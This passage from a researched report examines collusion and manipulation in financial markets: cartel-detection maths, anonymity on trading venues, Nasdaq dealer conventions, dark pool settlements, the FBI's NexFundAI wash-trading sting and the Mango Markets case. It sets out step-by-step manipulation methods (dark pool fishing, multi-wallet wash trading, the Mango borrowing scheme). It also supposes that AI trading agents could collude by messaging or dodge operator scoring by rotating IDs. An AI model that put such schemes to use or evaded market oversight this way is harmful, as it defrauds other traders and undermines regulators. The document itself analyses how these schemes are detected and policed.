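*b* × *q* × (*c* − *n*) / (1 − *b*) ≥ *d* − *c*.

The left side is the future profit that a deviating agent can expect to lose, and the right side is its immediate gain. For example, if *c* = 10, *d* = 16, *n* = 6 and *b* = 0.9, the condition becomes 36*q* ≥ 6, so *q* must be at least 1/6. If rivals would notice fewer than one in six deviations, cheating is profitable and the cartel collapses.

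These numbers are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If *b* is 0.99, a detection chance of 1.5% is enough. That value of *b* may be more realistic for agents that trade every second, since they have little reason to value the next round much less than the current one. But if *b* is 0.9 and the rivals punish for only two rounds, *q* has to be about 0.88.

The formula also leaves out punishments triggered by mistake, which are central to Green and Porter's model. Suppose bad luck sets off the permanent punishment with probability *f* in any round when nobody deviates. The condition then becomes

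*b* × (*q* − *f*) × (*c* − *n*) / [1 − *b* × (1 − *f*)] ≥ *d* − *c*.

With *f* = 5% and the original numbers, the required *q* rises from about 17% to 29%, because collusion is now worth less and loyal members risk punishment too. Dorner suggests that AI could help a cartel, because better estimates of demand would keep it from punishing members for ordinary bad luck.

### Full anonymity, pseudonyms and identification

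Under full anonymity, nobody can link an order to the agent behind it or to that agent's earlier orders. This lowers *q*, though not necessarily to zero. On a displayed exchange, agents can still see that someone has undercut them and respond by competing with everyone. In a dark pool, they don't see the order. If hiding orders and names cut *q* from 50% to 10% in the illustration, collusion would no longer hold.

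Stock exchanges and dark pools hide traders' identities from other traders but not from the regulator. This is better for enforcement than hiding them from everyone, because colluders struggle to monitor one another but the authorities can still trace an order to a client.

Lasting pseudonyms reverse this. Agents on a blockchain exchange can follow a wallet's trades, notice when its user stops colluding, and remember the wallet. Where the venue lets them choose trading partners, they can refuse to trade with that wallet and keep cooperating with the rest, without knowing who owns it. The authorities can study the same trades, but they cannot fine anyone until they identify the wallet's owner.

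Full identification makes monitoring just as easy for the colluders but adds a legal risk. If expected fines cost every cartel member 3 a round, including one that cheats, *c* in the illustration falls to 7 and *d* to 13, while *n* stays at 6. The required *q* then rises from 1/6 to 2/3. If expected fines reach 4 a round, colluding pays no more than competing, and even perfect monitoring can't sustain collusion.

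Pseudonyms may therefore be the worst case, because colluders can do most of the monitoring of each other that real names would allow, while the authorities have little to threaten them with. But this argument can fail in at least three ways.

- **The cheat can use a new wallet.** Its rivals then see a stranger undercutting them and don't know whom to punish, much as Stigler's firms struggled when customers kept changing. Pseudonyms help a cartel only if starting afresh is costly, for example because other agents avoid wallets with no history.
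- **The authorities may identify the owner later.** One name can then expose years of a wallet's trades. If colluders expect this, pseudonyms may deter them almost as well as real names, and the evidence against them will be better than in a fully anonymous market.
- **The agents may ignore identity.** The Q-learners in the earlier simulations responded only to prices and the asset's value. Giving each one a visible wallet address would have changed nothing unless their designers had also added the address to what they could observe.

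### Nasdaq dealers with and without their names

The best field evidence compares the named and anonymous quotes of human Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s. Dealers posted prices on a shared screen under their own names, usually in steps of an eighth of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that odd eighths, such as $20⅛, were virtually absent for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. With only quarters in use, the gap between the best buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. Christie and Schultz stressed that they had no conclusive proof of collusion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). An executive of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, called the study "slanderous".

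Two years later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that dealers had followed a pricing convention and sometimes enforced it by making harassing phone calls to those who broke it or refusing to trade with them. One trader recalled giving in to such calls as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". The average stock had eleven dealers, so the convention held in groups much larger than the pair of speculators in the main AI simulations.

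In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice accused 24 dealer firms of price-fixing. The department pointed out in its court filing that the shared screen made any deviation obvious, so other dealers could respond immediately. In the formula, *q* was close to 1.

Knowing who the dealers were also helped the investigators, but only once they started looking. Traders testified that the convention had existed for at least 30 years, and according to the SEC, the NASD knew of evidence for it by 1990. Because the dealers were known firms with recorded phone lines, the Department of Justice could listen to about 4,500 hours of calls and take more than 225 depositions. It found no original agreement but argued that the custom had become one. The firms settled without a trial or an admission, so the court never ruled on that argument.

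The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private network that displayed prices without names. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85% of their quotes beat the best price on Nasdaq. The SEC attributed this partly to anonymity, but gave more weight to the fact that Instinet prices didn't affect the public prices at which dealers filled customers' orders, so dealers had less reason to stop one another from competing there.

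A rule change in January 1997 largely removed that second explanation, because dealers' quotes on anonymous networks now counted towards the public best price. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, examined 87 stocks over ten days in September 1997, when most prices moved in sixteenths. When only the anonymous networks favoured by dealers offered the best price, it fell on an odd sixteenth 49% of the time, about what one would expect if dealers used all prices equally. When only a single dealer quoting under their own name offered the best price, the figure was 12%. Dealers paid to quote on the networks, although quoting by name was free.

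This is the most direct evidence that visible names helped dealers keep prices uncompetitive, but it has weaknesses. The researchers could not see who had posted an anonymous quote, so they inferred the type of trader from the network. Dealers also had other reasons to hide, such as wanting to sell shares they had bought from a well-informed client without alerting the market. Because dealers chose where to quote, the comparison may show only where they sent their most competitive prices. An association of electronic traders funded part of the research, and Whitcomb chaired the trading firm that supplied the data.

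### Later tests of anonymity

Anonymity seems to have made less difference when Nasdaq offered it on its own screen. From December 2002 dealers could hide their names before a trade, and from October 2003 their names stayed hidden afterwards too. *Liquidity providers' valuation of anonymity* (Benhami, 2006) compared 75 stocks in September and November 2003. Hiding names after the trade had no apparent effect on how dealers quoted, and the study found no evidence that anonymous quotes improved the best price by more than named ones.

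Benhami concluded that anonymity had not made dealers more competitive. However, the data begin nine months after dealers could first hide their names before a trade, so they cannot show the effect of that change. Nasdaq had also switched from fractions to decimal prices by then, so there may have been little of the old convention left for anonymity to disrupt.

Another possible reason is that dealers had little to gain from quoting better prices. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the focus on collusion understated the importance of preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer even if another is quoting a better price, as long as the favoured dealer matches it. Benhami likewise suggests that such practices may help explain the weak competition, in which case hiding names would not fix it.

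Benhami also reviews research on the Paris stock exchange, where the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed once the exchange hid traders' names before trades, but was wider when it hid them only afterwards. The explanation for the narrower gap is that well-informed traders no longer needed to bluff to stop others copying their quotes. The gap was wider when names were hidden only afterwards because traders found it harder to tell who was merely reducing a position, so they were less willing to share the risk. Neither explanation involves collusion, so a change in prices after an exchange hides names is weak evidence of collusion on its own.

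### From human dealers to AI agents

The AI simulations varied market noise, not whether traders could see one another's names, so their relevance to anonymous venues is inferred. The Q-learning agents never saw who had traded, yet they colluded through the price when noise was low. If hiding orders and names makes it harder to infer a rival's trades from prices, it should act like added noise and weaken this kind of collusion. However, very high noise also led to high profits in the simulations.

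Hiding rivals completely may not restore competition either. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) simulated 100 traders who learned by trial and error how much of their wealth to put into an asset. They could not observe one another's choices, a design meant partly to reflect markets with dark pools and hidden orders. Even so, prices were often uncompetitive. If everyone invests little, the price stays low for all of them. No trader has to detect or punish a cheat, so this outcome can occur even when *q* is zero.

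Pastushkov notes that Cartea and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in a simulated dealer market. Prices there became competitive with as few as five learners, and uncompetitive prices seemed to arise only when agents used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. Pastushkov's traders traded on a central exchange where anyone could supply liquidity, so the effect of hiding rivals may depend on the type of venue.

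Language-model agents may be able to get around anonymity by messaging each other. In one simulated auction covered by Ren and colleagues, sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. On a venue that hides names but carries messages, agents could tell each other which orders were theirs. The authorities would not know this unless the venue operator kept the messages and handed them over.

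## What do the dark pool cases show about policing a hidden market?

Only the operator of a dark pool can see every order in it, so users depend on the operator to protect them from exploitative traders. In settled US cases, regulators found that Barclays, Credit Suisse and the broker ITG had misled users about that protection. All three had commercial reasons to favour the traders they claimed to be guarding against, or to exploit the hidden orders themselves.

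### How a dark pool sets its price

A dark pool takes its prices from the exchanges that display orders. For US stocks, it uses the national best bid and offer, which are the highest price at which anyone on an exchange will buy and the lowest at which anyone will sell. Suppose these are $10.00 and $10.02. In POSIT, the pool run by ITG, a "passive" buy order would be priced at $10.00, a "midpoint" order at $10.01 and an "aggressive" order at $10.02, according to the SEC (2015). If the exchange quotes rise while an order waits, its price rises too.

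A trader can therefore change the price of a hidden trade by trading somewhere else. Klöck, Schied and Sun (2012), in *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool*, describe a strategy called "fishing". With invented numbers, it might go like this:

1. The manipulator sends small orders to the pool until one fills, which reveals a hidden order. Say it is an order to buy 50,000 shares at the midpoint.
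2. The manipulator buys on a displayed exchange and lifts the quotes to $10.04 and $10.06.
3. The manipulator sells 50,000 shares to the hidden buyer at the new midpoint, $10.05.

The buyer pays four cents a share too much, or $2,000. The manipulator's profit is that amount minus the cost of moving the quotes. Many pools let users set a minimum trade size, which helps because small test orders then can't trade against their orders.

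### When does moving the displayed price pay?

Klöck and colleagues leave fishing out of their model and ask whether manipulation can pay even without it. Their trader places a single order in the pool at the start, before any matching order has arrived, and then trades on the exchange. Matching orders reach the pool at random times. The trader can cancel the hidden order and must hold no shares at the end. The exchange price is

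price = *P*⁰ + γ × (net shares bought on the exchange so far) + *h*(current speed of buying),

where *P*⁰ is what the price would have been without the trader, with no expected drift up or down. The γ term is a permanent effect, and *h* is a temporary one that disappears when the trader stops. The pool uses the same price, except that only a fraction κ of the temporary effect may carry over. Price manipulation, in this paper, means that a trader who starts and ends with no shares can expect a profit.

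Suppose that selling 1,000 shares permanently lowers the price by ten cents (γ = 0.0001), and ignore the temporary effect. A trader with no shares places a hidden order to buy 1,000, then sells 1,000 borrowed shares on the exchange. The price falls from $10.00 to $9.90, and the trader gets $9.95 on average. If the hidden order fills at $9.90, the trader makes five cents a share, or $50. Buying the shares back on the exchange would have pushed the price back up to $10.00 and left no profit. The scheme works because buying in the pool does not push the price up. The hidden seller loses out, getting ten cents a share less than the price before the scheme began.

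The paper's main theorem gives three conditions that together rule out manipulation for every exchange model of this type and every time limit:

- The person on the other side of the hidden trade would otherwise have traded the same shares on the exchange, with the usual permanent effect on the price.
- Temporary moves in the exchange price do not affect the pool's price (κ = 0).
- A hidden fill of *y* shares carries an extra cost of at least γ*y*²/2.

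In the example, the extra cost is 0.0001 × 1,000² / 2 = $50, which cancels the profit. But the trader could first sell 2,000 shares, lowering the price to $9.80, then buy back half in the pool and half on the exchange for a profit of $150. The condition about the other side matters here because, if the hidden seller would otherwise have sold on the exchange, that sale would have made the trader's last 1,000 shares ten cents cheaper. In the model, the missed discount is a $100 cost, and the charge cancels the remaining $50.

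Klöck and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic. They expect real pools to pick up at least some temporary price moves, and pools do not seem to charge anything close to the required cost. But the theorem's conditions are strict because it covers every possible time limit and every form of temporary effect. In a particular market, manipulation may be unprofitable even without the charge.

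Manipulation can fail because the trader has too little time. Suppose κ is zero and trading ten shares a second costs an extra three cents a share, with the extra cost rising in proportion to speed. A trader who has to finish within a minute then cannot expect a profit, because moving the price that fast costs too much. Manipulation can also fail because the pool is busy. If hidden trades don't affect the exchange price and each incoming order is large enough to fill the trader's whole order, manipulation fails at any time limit as long as a match arrives at least once a minute on average. Presumably the hidden order fills before the trader has moved the price very far, which would make quiet pools more exposed to manipulation.

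The paper has no data on how often anyone uses this strategy. Its definition refers to profit, not intent, so an AI agent rewarded for profit could in principle learn the strategy, but the researchers did not test one. The strategy would be hard to detect because the exchange sees only some selling and the pool operator sees only a fill. An investigator would need records that cover both, such as the US Consolidated Audit Trail.

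### Four settlements

The main US cases concern dark pool operators' promises to protect users by sorting traders according to how they behaved or by keeping orders confidential.

| Operator and pool | Conduct | Settled | Paid | Admitted wrongdoing? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITG, POSIT (secret trading desk) | 2010–2011 | August 2015 | $20.3 million | Yes | SEC did not explain in its order |
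| Barclays, LX | 2011–2014 | January 2016 | $70 million | Yes | New York lawsuit, with help from former employees |
| Credit Suisse, Crossfinder and Light Pool | 2008–2014 | January 2016 | $84.3 million | No | SEC examination |
| ITG, POSIT (leaked trading data) | 2010–2017 | November 2018 | $12 million | No | SEC did not explain in its order |

The Barclays and Credit Suisse totals include payments to New York State, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016). The fraud provisions the SEC used, Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, do not require proof of intent.

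### Barclays and Credit Suisse: who counts as aggressive?

Barclays introduced Liquidity Profiling in December 2011. It rated traders in the LX pool from 0, the most aggressive, to 5, and users could refuse to trade with those rated 0 or 1. According to the SEC's order, whose summary appears in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016), staff sometimes overrode the ratings. Most changes made a rating stricter, but Barclays also moved some traders, including its own market-making desk, from 0 or 1 to 4 or 5 so that more of their orders would trade. As a result, users traded with aggressive traders they had blocked.

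Barclays also told users that it would "continuously police" LX and run surveillance reports every week, but it did neither. In October 2012 it removed its largest aggressive trader from a chart of the pool's "top 100 participants" and kept showing the chart to clients until May 2014.

An internal audit in December 2013 led Barclays to correct some deficiencies, according to SEC Actions' *SEC, NYAG Sanction Three Dark Pools*. The public learned of the problems six months later, when New York's attorney general sued. Former Barclays employees had helped the investigation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *N.Y. Attorney General Announces Fraud Charges Against Barclays* (2014). Barclays failed to get the suit dismissed. When the bank settled, regulators were not expected to charge any individuals, although Barclays had removed two employees from supervisory roles, according to Fortune's *Barclays,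 Credit Suisse to Settle With SEC in ‘Dark Pool’ Investigations* (2016).

Credit Suisse ran a similar system, "alpha scoring", in its Crossfinder dark pool. The scores depended partly on how the price moved just after a trade. If the price regularly rises after a trader buys, the people who sold to that trader lose out. Credit Suisse called the method objective and transparent and said it scored users every month. The SEC (2016) found that staff chose which measures to apply and did not score everyone monthly. They sometimes kept high-frequency firms, which trade very rapidly by computer, out of the worst category, "Opportunistic", even when their scores belonged there. Credit Suisse also ran a system, Crosslink, that alerted two high-frequency firms to clients' orders without telling the clients. Crosslink traded about 8.2 billion shares.

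Light Pool, a second Credit Suisse venue, displayed its best prices and so was not a dark pool. Credit Suisse promised to "kick out" opportunistic traders there, but the SEC (2016) found in a separate order that the firm did not apply the scoring during the first year. When it did, it scored each system ID separately and not the trader as a whole. It blocked one ID belonging to a global financial institution but let the same institution trade through 17 others.

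Credit Suisse also phoned firms mid-month if they connected directly to Light Pool and were heading for a bad score, which gave them time to change their trading. It didn't call clients who used its own algorithms, and it blocked 45 of their IDs without telling them, even though those algorithms had produced the bad scores.

### ITG: trading on hidden orders and passing them on

ITG advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker, meaning that it did not trade for its own account. In April 2010 it secretly began doing so through a desk called Project Omega. The desk had a live feed of orders that other brokers had given to ITG's algorithms. The SEC's example runs as follows:

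1. Omega sees that a client is about to buy a stock quoted at $10.00 to $10.02.
2. Omega buys the stock on a displayed exchange for $10.00.
3. ITG's algorithm sends the client's order to POSIT.
4. Omega sells to the client there for $10.02.

Omega's two cents a share depended on the client's order being "aggressive", so its staff checked with colleagues that the target clients' orders had that setting. The desk traded about 262 million shares with POSIT users. ITG made about $2.1 million in revenue from the whole project, and later gave up that revenue and paid an $18 million penalty.

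ITG's compliance department had banned the desk from seeing client orders. The executive in charge misled the department about how the strategies worked, and compliance learned the truth only when he admitted it in December 2010. ITG suspended the desk for less than two weeks. The desk then resumed trading without the live feeds but could still see who POSIT's users were. ITG did not tell its users or the SEC. It closed the desk in July 2011.

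In a second case, the SEC (2018) found that ITG sent two lists each morning to about ten high-frequency firms from 2010 to 2015. One list showed the 100 stocks with the most shares in certain orders sent to POSIT the day before, and the other showed the 100 with the most shares traded through such orders. A stock high on the first list but not on the second probably had buyers or sellers still waiting, and an ITG salesperson recommended comparing the lists for this reason. High-frequency users did not send that type of order, so the first list showed what everyone else wanted to trade. The second list included trades by users who had asked ITG not to advertise their trades.

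### The operator's conflict of interest

A pool's operator has reason to welcome the traders its other users want to avoid, because aggressive traders bring volume. Barclays changed ratings to get more orders filled, and ITG brought high-frequency firms into POSIT to increase trading and revenue. An operator with its own trading desk also competes directly with some of its users and can see their orders.

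Users had little chance of noticing, because they saw their own fills but not who was on the other side. They could not tell whether Barclays had given a trader the right rating. Asking did not always help. One user asked ITG twice whether it sorted clients into tiers, and ITG replied that nobody had a different level of access. In fact, it had split POSIT into two pools, with most high-frequency orders in one and institutional investors' waiting orders in the other.

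However, operators compete for users, who can leave, and Barclays developed Liquidity Profiling to stand out from rivals. The day after the New York lawsuit, the Wall Street Journal reported that Deutsche Bank, Royal Bank of Canada and ITG had stopped sending orders to LX (Huddleston, 2014, *Brokers reportedly ditching Barclays over ‘dark pool’ lawsuit*). ITG was still sending out its own daily lists at the time. The three reportedly left after the attorney general had gone public, two and a half years after the misconduct began. Competition rewarded operators for promising protection, because users couldn't tell whether they were getting it.

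Regulators chose which cases to bring, so the cases don't show how common such conduct was. They also involved several large pools, including LX and Crossfinder, which were each the second largest in the US at different times.

### Do the cases apply to AI agents?

None of the cases involved a learning agent. The traders used algorithms, and people designed Omega's strategies. The violations were false or missing statements by operators, weak protection of users' data and, at Credit Suisse, illegal order pricing. The SEC did not charge any trader with manipulation in these cases. The cases are therefore not evidence that AI agents manipulate dark pools, or that an operator would fail to spot one that did.

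Some of the weaknesses would matter with any trading software. If an operator scores IDs separately, a firm could run a different AI agent under each one and lose only the agent that scored badly. Credit Suisse's warnings also let traders adjust just enough to pass, and a learning agent that could see its score might do the same without a warning call. Both points are inferences from how the scoring worked, and nobody tested them in these cases.

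### What operators now have to disclose

At the time of the misconduct, operators described their pools to the SEC on the confidential Form ATS. ITG's users could not read its filings, which also left out Project Omega and the split pools. In June 2014 the SEC's chair said operators would have to give the regulator their rules for matching buyers and sellers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014).

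In July 2018 the SEC went further and adopted Form ATS-N, a public filing. An operator must describe how its pool matches and prices orders, how it sorts users, whether its own desks trade there, and who can see confidential data. Users can now compare pools, and a false answer can serve as written evidence in a later case.

But the form is the operator's own account. It does not list individual orders, each change to a trader's rating, or the names of the traders in each category. A user who read an accurate description of Liquidity Profiling would still not know whether Barclays had changed a particular trader's rating that morning. The form also covers only pools for exchange-listed stocks, so a venue that trades only crypto-assets does not file one.

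### Off-exchange cases from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent parallel is a case against Liquidnet, which runs several private trading venues. Mondo Visione's *Alternative Trading Systems Operator Liquidnet Charged With Violations Of Market Access Rule* (2025) reports that Liquidnet agreed in January 2025 to pay $5 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that for several years Liquidnet had let too many employees access users' confidential trading data and had misled users about its safeguards. It had also given customers a default credit limit of $1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Liquidnet Settles SEC Case for Improper Use of Customer Data* describes an earlier settlement over sales staff who used such data between 2009 and 2011.

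Two later SEC actions are less relevant. In September 2025 the SEC (2025) charged Bloomberg Tradebook with making false claims about the speed of its options data. A year later it fined OTC Link, an off-exchange operator, $575,000 for breaking rules on the reliability and security of trading systems (*SEC Censures OTC Link LLC Over Repeated Regulation SCI Failures*, 2026). Neither these cases nor Liquidnet's concerned AI agents or manipulation by traders.

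The SEC rarely brings cases against operators of such venues, which handle around 16% of US share trading, according to GRIP's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*. It may now bring even fewer, since Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the agency's decision to put fraud ahead of technical violations has sharply reduced its enforcement. False promises to users would still count as fraud, but the weak data controls that made Project Omega possible might not. The OTC Link fine shows that the SEC has not given up technical cases altogether.

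## How have authorities caught the people behind crypto trading bots?

US authorities have caught the people behind crypto trading bots mostly by posing as customers. In 2024 the FBI used its own crypto token and a sham company to attract firms that fake trading with bots. The firms' employees explained on video calls what the bots did and why, which gave prosecutors names and evidence of intent. Prosecutors have had much less success against traders who exploited the code of an open protocol, even when they knew who the traders were.

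### A token made by the FBI

The FBI's token, NexFundAI, ran on the Ethereum blockchain, had its own website, and traded on Uniswap, a blockchain exchange. Despite the name, the case had little to do with AI. The Justice Department describes bots that bought and sold to produce a chosen trading volume, and nothing in its account suggests that the bots learned.

People posing as the token's promoters talked to firms that called themselves market makers but also sold fake trading volume. Token creators had reason to buy it because some crypto exchanges list only tokens with enough trading, or waive their listing fees for heavily traded ones, and because a token that looks popular attracts buyers.

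Two employees of one such firm, ZM Quant, allegedly said on a video call in March 2024 that it would trade "maybe ten times per minute or twenty times a minute" to raise the volume and "pump the price", according to the Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* (2024). The indictment listed in OffshoreAlert's *USA v. ZM Quant Investment Ltd. et al* (2024) is dated 27 June, but the undercover operation continued for months afterwards.

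CLS Global, a firm registered in the United Arab Emirates with more than 50 staff, made its offer in July and August. The Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* (2025) quotes an employee who said on a video call that the firm's algorithm "basically does self-trades", and who also said, "I know that it's wash trading".

Liu Zhou, the founder of MyTrade, was just as open. He told the supposed promoters that his bot made "a buy and a sell in the same second", according to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “MyTrade” Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation* (2024). He said the aim was to find buyers "you don't know about or don't care about" and make them lose money. He also criticized his competitors CLS and Gotbit for keeping their clients uninformed. *The FBI created its own crypto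 token called ‘NexFundAI’* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that one defendant called himself the "mastermind" and asked for $2,000 upfront while arranging to meet in person.

On 9 October 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against 18 people and firms. Authorities had seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency, and bots that had faked trades in about 60 tokens were switched off. MyTrade's bots were still running the week before. On the day of the announcement, someone launched another token called NexFundAI, which Schwartz found trading at a total value of about $237,000.

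The fourth market maker, Gotbit, faced charges over work for real clients, not for NexFundAI. One client was Saitama, a token company that once had a market value of $7.5 billion. Before Saitama used a market maker, its leaders allegedly used the messaging app Telegram to coordinate small purchases from many wallets. One of them wrote that the goal was to "create an illusion of massive buys and new holders".

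### How many wallets hide one trader

If one wallet bought and sold the same token all day, anyone reading the blockchain would notice. The CLS employee said that the firm therefore traded "from multiple wallets so it's not visible". On an exchange like Uniswap, where traders deal with a shared pool of assets, the method might work as follows:

1. The firm opens 20 wallets and puts money and tokens in each.
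2. One wallet buys $100 of the token from the pool, which nudges the price up.
3. Another wallet sells about $100 of the token to the pool, which brings the price back down.
4. The bot repeats this with different wallets, varying the amounts and the timing.

Each pair of trades adds about $200 to the token's reported volume and costs the firm little more than fees. The two wallets never transact directly with each other, so neither transaction alone shows that one firm was behind both. Analysts have to link the wallets another way, such as by tracing the source of their money.

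A bot making 20 trades a minute, the rate ZM Quant's employees allegedly mentioned, would make 28,800 trades a day. If each trade were for $100, the token would show almost $2.9 million in daily volume without any real customers. MyTrade's website let clients order millions of dollars of fake trades a day for each token.

### The paperwork of fake trading

Firms that sell fake trading have to show their customers that they delivered it. A customer can see the token's volume rise but can't tell which trades the firm made, because fake trades are meant to look real. So the firms kept records that separated the fake trades from the real ones.

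CLS sent the supposed promoters a written proposal with a picture of its dashboard, which divided "total volume" into "CLS volume" and "external volume". Its traders then bought and sold NexFundAI on Uniswap and reported what their "volume generation algorithm" had done. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, allegedly kept spreadsheets comparing "Created Volume" with "Market Volume". MyTrade's clients entered the daily amount themselves under the heading "Volume Support", so the system could also hold evidence against them.

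The table shows what happened to the four firms.

| Firm | Main evidence described by prosecutors | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZM Quant | Video call, Telegram messages | Charged with two employees; allegations unproven | None reported |
| CLS Global | Video calls, proposal, dashboard, trading reports | Pleaded guilty in January 2025; three years' probation and a ban from US crypto markets | $428,059 in fines and seized cryptocurrency |
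| MyTrade | Conversations with the founder, client dashboard | Founder pleaded guilty in October 2024; wash-trading bots shut down permanently | None reported |
| Gotbit | Published interview, spreadsheets, sales talks | Firm and founder pleaded guilty in March 2025; eight months in prison for the founder, and the firm had to close | About $23 million forfeited |

The SEC's *ZM Quant Investment Ltd., Baijun Ou a/k/a Eric Ou, and Ruiqi Lau* (2024) announced a parallel civil case against ZM Quant and the same two employees. When a court sentenced Gotbit in June 2025, the Justice Department said Gotbit was the third market maker to resolve criminal charges of this kind, after MyTrade and CLS. ZM Quant was therefore the only one of the four whose criminal charges were still unresolved.

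The penalties varied widely. Gotbit's forfeiture was substantial, even though its clients had paid it tens of millions of dollars in total between 2018 and 2024, and it seems to account for most of the $25 million that authorities had seized. CLS paid far less, but it has to certify every year that it is staying out of US markets. MyTrade had to post a notice on its website stating that volume support is illegal wash trading.

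Prosecutors agreed to recommend no more than two years in prison for Andriunin (Department of Justice, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Plead Guilty to Market Manipulation*, 2025). He got eight months, followed by a year of supervised release (Department of Justice, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, 2025).

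Andriunin described his wash-trading code in a published interview in 2019, five years before his arrest. That year, one of Gotbit's founders also told the news site CoinDesk that the business was "not entirely ethical". Anyone could have known who was behind Gotbit and roughly what it did, so anonymity can't be the main reason it operated for so long.

### Would the public ledger have been enough?

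Investigators probably could not have identified anyone from the blockchain alone, because it shows only wallet addresses. They might eventually have got names from the companies where the wallets cashed out, but the undercover operation was faster. The FBI knew which firms it had hired, and presumably few outsiders had reason to trade a new token from an unknown company. It could also compare the firms' reports with the trades on the blockchain.

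The ledger probably helped investigators. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, says it supported the investigation. But much of the alleged manipulation was never recorded on a blockchain. Saitama's leaders allegedly paid for wash trades on the centralised exchanges BitMart, LBank and XT.com.

Spoofing on such an exchange leaves even less on the blockchain, because the false orders never turn into trades. In an earlier case, two men hired a South African firm whose bot placed more than $300 million in spoof orders and executed about $7 million in wash trades for a token called HYDRO, according to the Department of Justice. The scheme ran on a US-based exchange between October 2018 and April 2019, and the conspirators made about $2 million by selling HYDRO at inflated prices.

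Investigators might find it easier to prove intent from the ledger than to identify the trader. Once they have shown that one firm controls two wallets, it is hard to think of an honest reason for the firm to buy with one and sell with the other in the same second, thousands of times. A jury might infer intent from that pattern. But the defence could argue that market makers buy and sell all day for legitimate reasons, or that the bot malfunctioned. The employee's statement that "it's wash trading" makes both arguments very hard to defend. No jury weighed the evidence against CLS, MyTrade's founder or Gotbit, because all three pleaded guilty.

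Stings also work only on firms that sell their services to strangers. A token's creator who runs a private bot has nothing to sell to an undercover agent. Independent analysts cited by Schwartz estimate that 50% or more of trading is inflated, particularly on offshore exchanges. If that is roughly right, bots for 60 tokens were a small part of the problem.

### Naming a suspect is not the same as reaching one

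The authorities have since repeated the method. On 30 March 2026 they announced charges against ten executives and employees of Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) reports that the FBI had created several tokens this time. Prosecutors allege that the defendants planned to inflate a token's price and sell their own holdings at the inflated price.

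All ten defendants are foreign nationals, and at least five had reached a US court by the day of the announcement. Police had arrested two of those five at airports in New York and San Francisco, and Singapore had extradited the other three. Others under indictment may never face trial if they stay in countries that won't hand them over. Two of Gotbit's directors, both from Russia, still faced charges when a judge sentenced the firm in June 2025.

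Eslinger reports in *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport* (2026) that a judge sentenced one of the ten, a 26-year-old junior employee, to time served and ordered him to return to India. The judge found that he had played a "relatively minor role".

### Mango Markets: when the code permits the trade

The wash traders faked demand to attract buyers. Avraham Eisenberg's case raised a harder legal problem, because he got the money from a program that worked as written.

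Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by programs on a blockchain. Users could borrow against the value of their holdings, including unrealised profits on perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date. With invented numbers, the scheme works like this:

1. A trader opens two accounts on the platform. One bets that 100 million tokens will rise from five cents, and the other takes the opposite side.
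2. The trader buys the token heavily on other exchanges, and its price rises to 55 cents.
3. The winning account now shows a profit of $50 million, and the platform lends against it.
4. The trader withdraws the loan in other coins and never repays it. The token's price collapses, and the platform's other users bear the loss.

Eisenberg took about $110 million in October 2022. Nobody had to trace his wallets for long, because within days he said publicly that he was involved and believed the trades were legal. A jury convicted him in April 2024.

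Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict on 23 May 2025 for two reasons. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not linked the manipulative trades closely enough to New York for the case to be tried there. They had also failed to prove that Eisenberg made a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required, so the judge acquitted him of that charge. He vacated the convictions on the other two charges, fraud and manipulation, which prosecutors could try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

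WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge treated Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges separately. What Mango's code permitted was relevant to whether he had deceived Mango, but it did not excuse driving up the token's price elsewhere, which the judge assessed by its effect on the wider market. So a trader who moves a price on one venue to profit on another can't rely on the second venue's code as a complete defence.

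Prosecutors appealed Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal in early 2026, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers: a trap for other people's bots

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, programmers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 at the expense of automated traders. The traders' bots scanned Ethereum for pending purchases. When a large purchase was about to push up a token's price, a bot would buy the token first and arrange to sell it straight afterwards at the higher price.

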